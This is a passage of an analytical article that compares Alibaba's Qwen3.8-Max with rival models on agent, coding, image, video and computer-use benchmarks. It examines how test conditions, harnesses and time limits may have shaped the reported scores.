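Agents' Last Exam has one score for tasks passed and another that gives credit for partial work. Qwen3.8-Max and Opus 4.8 both passed 27.0% of the tasks, but Qwen3.8-Max scored 7.3 points higher with partial credit. It got further on the tasks it failed, which is little help to a customer who needs the finished work. Qwen says in its model card that the new generation completes long tasks "with greater reliability". Qwen3.8-Max passed more than twice as many tasks on this test as Qwen3.7-Max, which supports that claim, but it still failed roughly three in four.

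Toolathlon Verified tests agents on tasks that involve many software tools. Qwen3.8-Max completed 72.5% of the tasks on the first attempt, the lowest score of the four leading models but 22.8 points higher than its predecessor's.

Apart from PaperBench, its only win over Fable 5 here was on WideSearch, by 0.7 points. In that test, an agent collects many facts from the web and arranges them in a table. The score is

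F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R),

where P is the share of the agent's entries that are correct and R is the share of the required entries that it found. An agent that fills in 80 of 100 cells, all correctly, has P = 1 and R = 0.8, for a score of 0.89. The formula penalises both guessing and leaving gaps. Alibaba ran its own model and the rivals in different harnesses, so a lead this small is as good as a tie.

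RecreationBench, another of Alibaba's own benchmarks, combines coding with operating a computer, the skill that OSWorld tests. The agent gets a running application but no source code or internet access. It clicks and types to find out what the application does, then writes a copy from scratch. The applications run on Ubuntu, macOS, Windows, Android and the web.

Alibaba's press release says that Qwen3.8-Max "autonomously reconstructed the applications" but omits its score. The model scored 51.7, which suggests that many copies were incomplete or faulty. Fable 5 scored 56.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 16.2. Because Alibaba designed the test, Fable 5's win is more convincing than Qwen3.8-Max's lead over the others.

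### Training in simulated workplaces

Alibaba credits its model's progress to reinforcement learning in simulated work environments, where the model attempts jobs and a grading system scores the results. According to Qwen's launch post, the team varied the task (from a single job to several days' work), the workspace (from a few files to a large, disorderly set of folders) and the harness. Because the team varied these separately, it could combine them freely instead of building each environment by hand. As a hypothetical example, 50 tasks, ten workspaces and five harnesses would give 2,500 environments.

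Because the tasks varied widely, the grading system could run a program, judge a document or rendered page against written criteria, or send another agent to inspect the result. Separate software kept the mix of tasks, difficulty and harnesses balanced in each batch so that an unusual batch wouldn't disrupt training.

The team's average score on more than ten benchmarks rose from 0.474 to 0.725 as training expanded, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* (2026). Scores peaked at around 4,000 environments, then dipped slightly. The launch post's description of "steady, consistent performance gains" fits the curve only up to the peak.

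The curve is fairly good evidence that the training worked, because it follows one model as it trains. But the team added environments and computing power at the same time, so the curve doesn't show how much each contributed. Qwen also reports similar scores in five harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, which suggests that the model's skills don't depend on any one harness. Testing it in a harness not used in training would be a stricter check.

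### A simulated year of running shops

E-Commerce Bench tests whether an agent can run a business for a simulated year. According to Qwen's launch post, Qwen3.8-Max came first, turning ¥100,000 into ¥416,252. That was 38% more than second-placed GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The Decoder also called GLM 5.2 the runner-up. Neither source gives results for Fable 5 or Sol.

Both took the test, and both finished far ahead. The full results are in a paper from Alibaba's own Qwen team and its collaborators. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *E-Commerce Bench*, put 18 models through five simulated years each. These are the first seven, with Gemini 3.1 Pro added:

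| Place | Model | Average final assets | Standard deviation | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ¥1,431,000 | ¥314,000 | 0 of 5 |
| 2 | Fable 5 | ¥805,000 | ¥188,000 | 0 of 5 |
| 3 | GPT-5.5 | ¥702,000 | ¥616,000 | 2 of 5 |
| 4 | Opus 4.8 | ¥498,000 | ¥231,000 | 0 of 5 |
| 5 | Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | ¥416,000 | ¥111,000 | 0 of 5 |
| 6 | GLM 5.2 (high effort) | ¥301,000 | ¥124,000 | 0 of 5 |
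| 7 | Kimi K3 | ¥265,000 | ¥110,000 | 0 of 5 |
| 14 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | ¥130,000 | ¥130,000 | 2 of 5 |

GLM 5.2 ranked second only among the ten models that the paper classes as open-weight. That group includes Qwen3.7-Max, whose weights Alibaba never released. The paper attributes the ¥416,252 to the July preview, while the launch post gives the same figure for Qwen3.8-Max.

In the simulation, the agent may run up to four online shops at once. Each working day has 600 minutes, and nearly every action uses some of them, from ten minutes for checking the bank balance to an hour for opening a shop. The agent chooses products, bargains with suppliers, sets prices and ships orders. It pays suppliers immediately, but revenue stays in escrow for nine days after shipping, and the agent must then withdraw the money before spending it. A profitable shop can therefore run out of cash, and the run ends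 after ten days in a row with a negative bank balance.

Bargaining matters because suppliers hide the lowest price they will accept. In one test case, a supplier opened at ¥149.81 for an item that sells for about ¥199.75, but would have accepted ¥101.27. That left ¥98.48 for the two sides to divide, and an agent that took the first offer would have captured about half. On average, the Qwen preview captured 71% of the amount available, which would mean paying about ¥130 here. Fable 5 captured 77% and Sol 67%. Ordinary software makes each supplier's decisions, and a language model only puts them into words, so an agent can't persuade a supplier to sell below its limit.

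Five runs are too few to establish the lead over GLM 5.2. The difference between the averages is about ¥115,000. With the standard deviations in the table, its standard error, in thousands of yuan, is

√((111² + 124²) ÷ 5) ≈ 74.

The lead is about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. Opus 4.8's lead over the Qwen preview is even less certain. By the same calculation, Fable 5 is four standard errors ahead of the preview and Sol is nearly seven ahead, so those gaps are very unlikely to be due to chance.

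The preview did stand out for learning from earlier deals. Fan and colleagues looked at repeat orders of the same item from the same honest supplier, and measured how much more each agent paid than its best price so far. They then divided that overpayment by what it would have been if the same prices had come in random order. A ratio below 1 means the agent tended to get better prices as the year went on. The Qwen preview had a ratio of 0.83 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.92. The other 16 models were all above 1, including Sol at 1.22 and Fable 5 at 1.57.

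This supports Alibaba's claim that its model learns during a long task, although that skill had less effect on the final balance than others did. Of the 576 suppliers, 152 were fraudulent, and they received 18.5% of Sol's spending on purchases, compared with 6.1% of the Qwen preview's. Sol still ended the year with more than three times as much money as the Qwen preview.

The paper gives no human score for comparison, but *MerchantBench*, a similar year-long simulation, does. The best of the eight models it tested, which didn't include Qwen3.8-Max, ended with 27.3% of the human participants' average assets. Quadrupling the starting money may therefore be well short of what a competent shopkeeper would achieve.

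### The demonstrations

Alibaba reports that Qwen3.8-Max worked without human help in its four main demonstrations. In one, the model was given a set of graphics processors and a recent research paper, but no starter code. The paper, *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning*, proposes a way to choose the most useful training examples for a language model when there are too many to use. The model spent about 37 hours reproducing the paper's six main findings and another 88 trying to improve on the method. In those 125 hours, it wrote about 7,600 lines of code and ran 33 rounds of training. The code had to run, which PaperBench does not require in Code-Dev mode.

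The model tested 18 of its own ideas, and the best one beat the paper's method by 2.7 points on AIME24, a 2024 mathematics exam. The exam has only 30 questions, so 2.7 points is less than one question. Choosing the best of many attempts also inflates the result. If none of the 18 ideas helped and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best would still look about 2.7 points better on average. To rule this out, the team would need to test the chosen method on questions that weren't used to choose it. Alibaba's press release mentions "novel methodologies that outperformed the original papers", but the launch post describes only one paper and one improved method.

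Another demonstration used a contest from the WWW2025 conference, hosted on Alibaba Cloud's Tianchi platform. Contestants had to use online shoppers' messages and screenshots to work out what the shoppers wanted. Within 24 hours, Qwen3.8-Max trained several smaller models and combined their answers by weighted vote. It raised its accuracy from 0.60 to 0.853 over 45 submissions, using each score to adjust the next submission.

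Qwen3.8-Max beat 458 of 526 human teams, or 87%. The press release says only that the model "outperformed human participants", which could easily be misread as all of them. The other 68 teams did at least as well, so the model would have placed about 69th. That is still a strong result for one day's work. But the contest dates from 2025, so the model was probably competing against a finished leaderboard, and its training data may have included descriptions of successful entries.

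In the chip demonstration, Qwen3.8-Max designed a small encryption circuit and tried to use as few logic gates, the basic elements of a chip, as it could. Its first working design had 8,298 gates and its last had 678, after about 500 interactions with the design software. Qwen reports that this was the best result of any model that tried the task. When the model laid out both designs as physical chips, the last took up 81% less area than the first.

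The comparison is with the model's own first attempt, however, which was wasteful. One change at interaction 22, which replaced a large division circuit with repeated subtraction, removed 6,288 gates, or 83% of the total saving. The launch post emphasises that the model was still making major changes after hundreds of interactions. The model did merge several modules between interactions 170 and 252, saving 142 gates, but everything after that saved only 87. A human expert's design for the same circuit would be a better baseline. The measured version also works with 16-bit numbers, while modern RSA encryption uses numbers of at least 2,048 bits.

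The launch post also describes shorter office jobs, but provides even less evidence for judging the results. In one, Qwen3.8-Max marked 1,284 clauses as relevant in hundreds of legal documents within an hour. The post omits how many clauses the model missed or marked wrongly, which a law firm would need to know.

A successful run proves that the model can do a job at least once. Staying on course for 125 hours is notable in itself, since an agent can lose track of its goal or repeat its mistakes long before that. But one run can't show how often the model succeeds, and Alibaba hasn't said how many attempts it made. If a model succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

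1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A model that succeeds one time in five has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Even if Alibaba attempted each job only once, a single success is weak evidence of a high success rate.

### Can outsiders check oh-my-cli?

In the longest demonstration, which is also the easiest to inspect, Alibaba asked Qwen3.8-Max to build oh-my-cli, an agent harness that improves itself. Alibaba published the result on GitHub, as Xinhua's *Alibaba unveils latest AI model with enhanced coding, reasoning capabilities* (2026) also reported. A public list of issues collected user requests, ideas from other projects and faults found by the model's own tests. The model picked an issue, wrote the code, ran the tests and merged the change if they passed. By 30 July, after about 16 days, the project had 265 commits (saved sets of changes), 127 pull requests (proposals to merge changes)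 and 151 issues.

These numbers measure activity, not quality. A hundred commits can add a valuable feature or repair the damage from the previous hundred. But anyone can download and run the software, read the changes in sequence, and judge whether they improved it. The other demonstrations give outsiders much less to check.

Readers can't tell from the repository alone whether the model worked without help. A GitHub history records only what somebody put there, though Qwen calls this one a complete trace of the project. A person can make commits through a bot's account, and private instructions, manual restarts or abandoned earlier attempts might not show up in the history. Counting back sixteen days from 30 July puts the start at 14 July, five days before Alibaba showed even the preview, so the model that started the project may differ from the one on sale since August.

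Full logs of every prompt and action would help, but repeating the run would help more. Because the weights are open, anyone with enough hardware could give Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B the same assignment and an empty folder several times and count how often it produces a usable program.

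## How did it compare with Gemini 3.1 Pro on images, video and computer use?

Alibaba's second table covers images, video and computer use, and Qwen3.8-Max beats Gemini 3.1 Pro in 49 of the 51 rows where Gemini has a score. The other four rows have no Gemini score. Gemini wins only on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of medical questions with images (80.7 against 80.4), and WorldVQA, which asks a model to identify what a picture shows (54.0 against 53.2).

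The scores come from Qwen's launch post. Because the open weights handle text only, outsiders can rerun these tests only through Alibaba's API.

The next table counts the rows Qwen3.8-Max won and lost in each of Alibaba's groups. There are no ties. Where a row has two scores, the count uses the first, except on OSWorld 2.0, where it uses partial credit.

| Group | Against Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average lead over Gemini | Against Fable 5 | Against GPT-5.6 Sol |
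|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning over images | 11–1 | 7.7 | 11–0 | 10–2 |
| Visual agents and coding | 11–0 | 21.0 | 3–9 | 8–4 |
| Documents and office | 7–0 | 6.3 | 7–0 | 7–0 |
| Real-world and spatial | 4–0 | 11.5 | 3–1 | 4–0 |
| Perception | 9–1 | 8.7 | 9–1 | 9–1 |
| Video | 7–0 | 5.0 | 3–3 | 8–2 |
| All rows | 49–2 | 10.5 | 36–14 | 46–9 |

Gemini is the oldest of the four rivals, and Alibaba's previous model for images, Qwen3.7-Plus, already outscores it in 33 of the 51 rows. Qwen3.8-Max's two largest leads over Gemini are on QwenBlenderBench (46.9 points), which involves 3D modelling, and RecreationBench (35.5 points), both of which Alibaba built. Without these two tests, its average lead in visual agents and coding drops from 21.0 points to 16.5.

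More surprisingly, Qwen3.8-Max beats Fable 5 on 36 of 50 rows here, although it lost to Fable 5 more than twice as often as it won on text and coding. But 12 of Fable 5's 14 wins come from visual agent and coding tests, or from video tests that add a memory system or web search. Qwen3.8-Max does better at answering questions about an image, while Fable 5 usually does better at longer tasks that depend on one.

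### Images and documents

| Benchmark | Qwen3.8-Max | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 82.3 | 80.5 | 81.2 | 83.0 | 79.0 |
| OmniDocBench 1.5 | 92.1 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| CC-OCR-Bench-V2 | 79.6 | 68.9 | 72.4 | 68.0 | 72.7 |
| CountQA | 82.4 | 72.8 | 63.1 | 68.6 | 77.0 |
| VLMsAreBiased | 88.3 | 74.1 | 61.2 | 59.8 | 36.6 |
| ERQA | 77.8 | 68.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 69.8 |
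| SURDS | 77.8 | 64.0 | 79.4 | 63.0 | 77.2 |
| VideoMME (with subtitles) | 90.4 | 86.7 | none | 89.5 | 88.0 |
| VideoMME v2 (with subtitles) | 68.3 | 66.9 | 52.2 | 71.1 | 59.7 |
| LVBench | 81.8 | 75.1 | none | 78.8 | 76.2 |

MMMU-Pro consists of university-level questions about charts, diagrams and other images. Qwen3.8-Max scored 1.8 points higher than Gemini and 0.7 lower than Sol. Alibaba took the Gemini and Sol scores from their makers, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists the same figures for both. Alibaba measured Fable 5's score itself. All four models scored within 2.5 points of each other, so the test is a poor way to rank them.

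OmniDocBench measures how accurately a model turns a page, including its tables and formulas, into structured text. Qwen3.8-Max's 2.1-point lead over Gemini is again small, and Qwen3.7-Plus already led Gemini by two-thirds of that. Qwen3.8-Max's lead is much larger on CC-OCR-Bench-V2, which tests reading text in images.

Qwen3.8-Max's largest improvement over Qwen3.7-Plus in the table is on VLMsAreBiased, where the score rose from 36.6 to 88.3. The benchmark tests counting with altered pictures of familiar things, such as an animal with an extra leg. A model that relies on prior knowledge of animals instead of the picture gets the answer wrong.

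On four tests, Alibaba also reports scores with a code interpreter, a tool that lets a model write and run programs, for example to crop or enlarge part of an image. The first number in each cell is the score without it:

| Benchmark | Qwen3.8-Max | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision | 82.0 / 91.3 | 55.9 / 68.3 | 42.5 / 90.5 | 65.5 / 88.9 |
| MathVision | 95.2 / 97.7 | 87.4 / 95.7 | 92.7 / 98.6 | 90.8 / 97.8 |
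| CharXiv (reasoning questions) | 88.4 / 93.5 | 84.4 / 89.9 | 87.9 / 93.5 | 85.1 / 89.1 |
| ZeroBench | 24.0 / 49.0 | 17.0 / 23.0 | 20.0 / 46.0 | 22.0 / 35.0 |

BabyVision consists of visual puzzles that young children can solve. Qwen3.8-Max leads Fable 5 on it by 39.5 points without the code tool and by 0.8 with it. With the tool, Fable 5 also matches Qwen3.8-Max on CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, and overtakes it on MathVision. Much of Qwen3.8-Max's perception advantage over Fable 5 would therefore matter little to customers whose software lets the model run code. Gemini 3.1 Pro gains less from the tool and remains behind Qwen3.8-Max on all four tests.

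### Space and video

ERQA tests spatial reasoning that a robot needs, such as judging which way to move a gripper. Google DeepMind created the test, but Gemini scored the lowest of the four models, 9.8 points behind Qwen3.8-Max. On LingoQA, which asks about driving scenes, Qwen3.8-Max scored 84.8 and Gemini scored 66.8. Fable 5 scored slightly higher than both on SURDS, another driving test.

The video results are closer. Qwen3.8-Max leads Gemini by 3.7 points on VideoMME and by 1.4 on its second version, where Sol beats both. Qwen leads Gemini by 6.7 points on LVBench, which uses long videos.

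Alibaba advertises that Qwen3.8-Max can find a particular moment in more than 100 hours of footage. The closest tests in the table are LVBench and EgoLife, both run with a memory system that keeps notes on a video so the model doesn't have to take in all of it at once. Alibaba built the system on its own plugins, but Fable 5 still scored higher with it than Qwen did, by 90.1 to 85.6 on LVBench and 82.3 to 80.3 on EgoLife. Gemini has no score on either.

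### Evidence from outside the table

*Gemini 3.1 Pro vs Qwen3.8 Max* (2026), published by the computer-vision software company Roboflow, broadly supports Alibaba's figures. In November, Qwen3.8-Max scored higher than Gemini in Roboflow's tests of counting (81.1 against 71.6), object detection (76.7 against 67.4), reasoning (75.9 against 72.2) and reading text (74.0 against 72.6). Gemini did clearly better on identification (100.0 against 88.5).

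The counting gap is almost the same as on CountQA. Gemini's win on identification fits its narrow lead on WorldVQA, and suggests that it may be better at recognising things than Alibaba's table implies. Gemini was also faster, averaging 8.4 seconds per answer against 18.9 for Qwen3.8-Max, but Qwen3.8-Max cost slightly less per image ($0.008 against $0.010).

Alibaba's text table has no Gemini column, but OpenAI and Google have published Gemini scores on some of the same tests. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, OpenAI lists Gemini at 94.3%, above Qwen3.8-Max's 92.6%. On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, Google's model card lists Gemini at 44.4%, compared with 43.6% for Qwen3.8-Max. With tools, Gemini scores 51.4% and Qwen3.8-Max scores 56.2%.

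Gemini 3.1 Pro is about level with Qwen3.8-Max on answering hard questions from memory, but far behind on long coding tasks. OpenAI lists Gemini at 11.8% on DeepSWE, where Qwen3.8-Max scored 56.6%.

### OSWorld-Verified

Computer use means operating a computer as a person would, by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. These are the rows of Alibaba's table that test it most directly:

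| Benchmark | Qwen3.8-Max | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8 | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 86.1 | 76.2 | 85.0 | 83.2 | 83.4 | 73.3 |
| OSWorld 2.0, binary | 19.4 | 7.8 | none | none | 20.6 | 2.8 |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial | 46.7 | 30.6 | 66.1 | 62.6 | 54.8 | 21.5 |
| ScreenSpot Pro | 84.5 | 68.1 | 87.3 | 81.3 | 82.3 | 79.0 |
| AndroidWorld | 85.3 | 70.7 | 88.8 | 77.6 | 75.0 | 81.0 |
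| MobileWorld | 77.8 | 58.1 | 85.5 | 76.9 | 67.5 | 51.2 |
| WebArena-Verified | 66.8 | 64.3 | 71.3 | 69.7 | 67.9 | 55.3 |

The best-known of these tests is *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has 369 tasks. Testers may leave out the eight that depend on Google Drive. The label "Verified" refers to major repairs to the tasks and scoring scripts in July 2025.

Each task gives the agent an instruction and a virtual machine, a simulated computer running the Ubuntu operating system. In one example from Epoch AI, a presentation is open and the agent must duplicate the last two slides. The agent looks at the screen, writes short commands that move the mouse or press keys, then looks again. When it stops, a script checks only the final state, as on Terminal-Bench, so an agent may edit a spreadsheet with a program instead of clicking through cells. About 8% of the tasks are impossible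 by design, and the agent passes these by recognising that they can't be done.

The median task takes six actions, and people in the original study needed about two minutes per task. They completed 72.36% of the tasks. All four models now score above that baseline, though it dates from before the repairs.

Qwen3.8-Max has a solid lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro of 9.9 points, or about 36 tasks. *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) gives the same 76.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a score that Google DeepMind measured itself over five runs. The newer Gemini 3.5 Flash model reached only 78.4%.

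By Alibaba's figures, Qwen3.8-Max leads Fable 5 by about four tasks. Alibaba's 85.0% for Fable 5 matches the figure R&D World (2026) reproduced from Anthropic's system card. But the benchmark's organisers got 86.0% when they ran Fable 5 themselves on 1 August, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results. Qwen3.8-Max beats that score by 0.1 points, less than one task. Repeated runs of the same model on that leaderboard often differ by a point or more.

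Qwen3.8-Max was not on the leaderboard on 7 August, four days after its launch. The highest score, 90.2%, came from an agent system that could also run code, built by the company Intelligence Indeed.

Faults in the test matter more than a lead of this size. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 57 OSWorld attempts that the scripts had marked as failures. The agent had succeeded in eight of them, and two more involved broken tasks, one of which asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. Qwen3.8-Max failed about 50 tasks. If the same share of those verdicts (10 of 57, or 17.5%) were wrong, about nine tasks would be affected, more than twice its lead over Fable 5 in Alibaba's table. The top models may have few valid tasks left to solve.

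### OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the same research group, XLANG Lab, has 108 much longer tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim by reading the rules in a PDF, finding receipts in an email account and matching them to bank charges. A new email may arrive halfway through and change what the agent should claim. If the evidence conflicts, the agent is supposed to ask the user.

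A script checks the final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task, which carry different weights. A judge model decides about 12% of the total score, for matters such as whether an email is appropriate. If s is the weighted share of checkpoints that an agent passes on a task, and N is the number of tasks, then

binary score = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) ÷ N,

partial score = 100 × (sum of s over all tasks) ÷ N.

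An agent that passes 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task has a partial score of 96 and a binary score of zero. The partial score distinguishes better between weak agents, because most of them complete almost no tasks.

Qwen3.8-Max completed about 21 of the 108 tasks, while Gemini completed about eight. But its partial-credit score was 19.4 points below Fable 5's and 15.9 below Sol's. It also trailed Opus 4.8 on both task completion and partial credit.

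Alibaba's table has no binary scores for Fable 5 or Sol. Steel.dev, a site that tracks agent benchmarks, lists a separate test of Sol by Snorkel AI, which helped create OSWorld 2.0. In that test, Sol's binary score was 27.3%, or about 30 tasks, and its partial score was 62.7%.

Differences between testers are unlikely to explain gaps this large. Snorkel's partial score for Sol is within 0.2 points of OpenAI's, and Anthropic's score for Opus 4.8 (55.7%) is within a point of XLANG Lab's. The benchmark has had more than one release, and Alibaba does not specify in its notes which one it used. But OpenAI's later score for Sol, on part of the August release, was 65.7%, only about three points higher than its earlier one. Qwen3.8-Max has no official result on this benchmark or on OSWorld-Verified. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) noted in September that the organisers had not updated their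 list since 25 June.

The two scores also show how far a model gets on the tasks it doesn't finish. For Qwen3.8-Max, the average credit on those tasks is

(46.7 − 19.4) ÷ (100 − 19.4) ≈ 34%.

The same calculation for Snorkel's test gives 25% for Gemini, 43% for Opus 4.8 and 49% for Sol. Qwen3.8-Max finished nearly as many tasks as Opus 4.8 but got less done on the tasks it didn't finish. On Agents' Last Exam, it was the other way round.

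In the OSWorld results, Qwen3.8-Max is level with Fable 5 on tasks that take a person a few minutes, but well behind Fable 5 and Sol on tasks that take an hour or more, even though Alibaba promotes it for long-horizon work. These results don't support a general claim that it leads in computer use.

Poor aim with the mouse is probably not the main reason, since Qwen3.8-Max beats Sol by 3.2 points on ScreenSpot Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right button on a crowded professional screen. XLANG Lab's study, which predates the model, found that agents generally handled individual actions well but forgot conditions, missed new information, guessed instead of asking and failed to check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes. None of the models in the study's comparison by task length completed a task longer than 163 minutes.

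Qwen3.8-Max still scored more than twice as high as Qwen3.7-Plus on partial credit, 46.7 against 21.5. Part of the gain may be due to settings, because XLANG Lab ran the older model with thinking switched off. Other developers have also made progress. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a partial score of 89.3% on part of OSWorld 2.1, a newer version whose scores are not directly comparable.

### Phones and websites

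Fable 5 also leads on AndroidWorld and MobileWorld, which test an agent on mobile tasks, some involving several apps. Qwen3.8-Max is 3.5 points behind Fable 5 on AndroidWorld and 7.7 behind on MobileWorld, but ahead of Sol on both. It leads Gemini by 14.6 and 19.7 points respectively. Qwen3.7-Plus had already passed Gemini on AndroidWorld but was 6.9 points behind it on MobileWorld.

Relative to the other models, Qwen3.8-Max did worst on web tasks. On WebArena-Verified, which gives agents tasks on working copies of websites, it scored below Fable 5, Sol and Opus 4.8. It beat Gemini by 2.5 points, its smallest lead over Gemini in any of these tests. Dong and colleagues judged that five of 23 recorded failures in the original WebArena were wrongly marked. In one, the scoring script rejected a correct list of five book recommendations. WebArena-Verified is meant to correct such errors, but if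 even a few remain, a 2.5-point gap is too small to show that Qwen3.8-Max is better than Gemini on web tasks.

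## Did the test conditions favour Alibaba's model?

Several test conditions probably favoured Qwen3.8-Max, but not by enough to change the overall result, since it lost to Fable 5 on most text and coding benchmarks. The conditions matter most where results are close, as in its win over Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and its near-even record against GPT-5.6 Sol.

Alibaba attached 20 notes to its text table and 16 to the table for images, video and computer use. These conditions are the most likely to have affected a comparison:

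| Benchmark | Condition | Likely effect on Qwen3.8-Max's standing |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Five hours per task for Qwen3.8-Max; rivals' scores from other testers | Helps |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Better score from two harnesses | Helps slightly, if the rivals had only one |
| SWE-bench Pro | Alibaba repaired faulty tasks | Helps, if the Claude scores come from the original tasks |
| WideSearch | Alibaba's own harness for Qwen3.8-Max, Claude Code for rivals | Probably helps |
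| SkillsBench | A different harness for each developer's models | Unclear |
| PaperBench | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | None, or hurts |
| MathVision | Rivals got the better result from two prompts | Hurts slightly |
| Humanity's Last Exam with tools | Fable 5's score is really that of Mythos 5 | Hurts |
| Other Fable 5 rows | Opus 4.8 may have answered some requests | Helps against Fable 5 |
| Five in-house benchmarks | Alibaba designed and ran them | Probably helps, mainly against Sol |

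### A two-point lead on Terminal-Bench

Qwen ran Qwen3.8-Max in Claude Code for up to five hours per task. For the rivals, it used the "best published score across harnesses". Artificial Analysis measured Fable 5's 84.6 with the Terminus 2 harness, and OpenAI measured Sol's 88.8 with its own harness, Codex.

Using the highest published score helped the rivals. Fable 5 scores 83.1% in Claude Code on Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard. If Alibaba had used that score, its lead would have grown from 2.0 points to 3.5, so the choice of harness doesn't explain the lead.

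The time limit may well explain it. Vals AI, a company that tests models from many developers, ran all of them on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Terminus 2 with a time limit. Its results, as of 1 October 2026, look very different:

| Model | Alibaba's table | Vals AI | Difference | Average time per task at Vals AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 86.6 | 67.4 | −19.2 | 14 min 51 s |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.6 | 71.9 | −12.7 | 15 min 30 s |
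| Fable 5 | 84.6 | 80.5 | −4.1 | 8 min 25 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8 | 85.8 | −3.0 | 6 min 13 s |

Here Qwen3.8-Max is 13.1 points behind Fable 5 instead of two ahead. The two slow models lost far more points than the two fast ones, as one would expect if the time limit cut them off. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which averaged less than seven minutes, scored 70.8%, almost the same as on the official leaderboard. This suggests that the time limit mattered but doesn't prove it, because hard tasks take longer and also fail more often. A slow server also has the same effect as a slow model.

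Alibaba compared its result, obtained with a five-hour limit, with scores from testers who may have stopped the models much sooner. Anthropic, for example, kept the benchmark's standard time limits when it measured Fable 5 at 84.3%. A five-hour limit is still reasonable for measuring what a model can eventually do.

Testers also get different scores for the same model in the same harness. For Opus 4.8 in Terminus 2, Artificial Analysis got 84.6%, Terminal-Bench 74.6% and Vals AI 71.9%. They may have used different reasoning effort, memory or time limits. Anthropic found that Terminus 2 caused 2.7 times as many timeouts as the mini-SWE-agent harness at one high effort setting.

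Scores still differ somewhat even when testers try to match their settings. Anthropic and Harbor, which maintains the official leaderboard, both ran GPT-5.5 in mini-SWE-agent at the same effort. Anthropic got 83% and Harbor got 81%, a difference as large as Qwen3.8-Max's lead over Fable 5.

Sol's score has a similar problem. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) lists OpenAI's own result for GPT-5.5 as 88.0%, but the official leaderboard has the same model at 83.4% in Codex. If OpenAI's testing method also raised Sol's score, Sol's 2.2-point lead over Qwen3.8-Max is no more reliable than Qwen3.8-Max's lead over Fable 5.

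### Different harnesses for different models

A harness also controls which past outputs stay in the model's context and what happens when the model gets stuck. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) kept the model and tasks the same and changed only how one harness shortened old tool output and responded to stalled work. Complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. Lewis used a small context of 20,480 tokens, where such changes matter most. Alibaba allowed about 256,000 tokens on several of its coding tests, so the effect there should be smaller.

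No harness is best for every model. On the official Terminal-Bench leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scores 5.2 points higher in Codex than in Terminus 2, while Gemini 3 Pro scores 8.1 points lower in Google's harness than in Terminus 2. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) also found that the direction of the effect changes with the model. It cites an earlier experiment in which ten runs of one unchanged setup differed by up to 6 points, so a single run in each harness is weak evidence of which one suits a model better.

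*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested an older Alibaba model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, and another company's model in three harnesses. Each harness tended to produce its own kind of failure with both models. Vats and Golev conclude that models can be validly compared when the harness is fixed. By that standard, Alibaba's rows for Terminal-Bench, WideSearch and SkillsBench compare combinations of model and harness rather than models alone.

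Epoch AI notes that some harnesses set or adjust a model's reasoning effort in ways the tester can't see or correct, which is another reason to treat the model and harness as a unit.

On WideSearch, Alibaba ran its own model in its own harness, Qwen-Agent, and the others in Claude Code. A developer's own harness can help its model a lot. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a gain of 14 to 16 points for Grok 4 on a coding test when testers switched to the harness of its developer, xAI. Fable 5 also ran in its own developer's harness, but Claude Code is mainly a coding tool and WideSearch tests web research, so the setup probably favoured Qwen3.8-Max.

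The SkillsBench test conditions show no clear sign of favouring Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba ran every model itself, with the Claude models in Claude Code, Sol in Codex and its own models in OpenCode, an open-source harness. Fable 5 and Sol each ran in their own developer's harness, and both beat Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba doesn't explain why it chose OpenCode here when it used Claude Code for most of its coding tests.

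On DeepSWE, Alibaba tried Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent and reported the higher score. Taking the better of two results raises a score even if the harnesses are equally good, because it keeps the luckier one. If two results vary independently around the same average with a standard deviation of s, the higher one will on average exceed it by

s ÷ √π ≈ 0.56 × s.

With a standard deviation of 2 points, taking the better of two tries adds about 1.1 points to Qwen3.8-Max's score. It's unclear whether the rivals also had two tries. Either way, Qwen3.8-Max scored more than 13 points below both Fable 5 and Sol in this row, so the extra points don't change the result.

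### Repaired tasks on SWE-bench Pro

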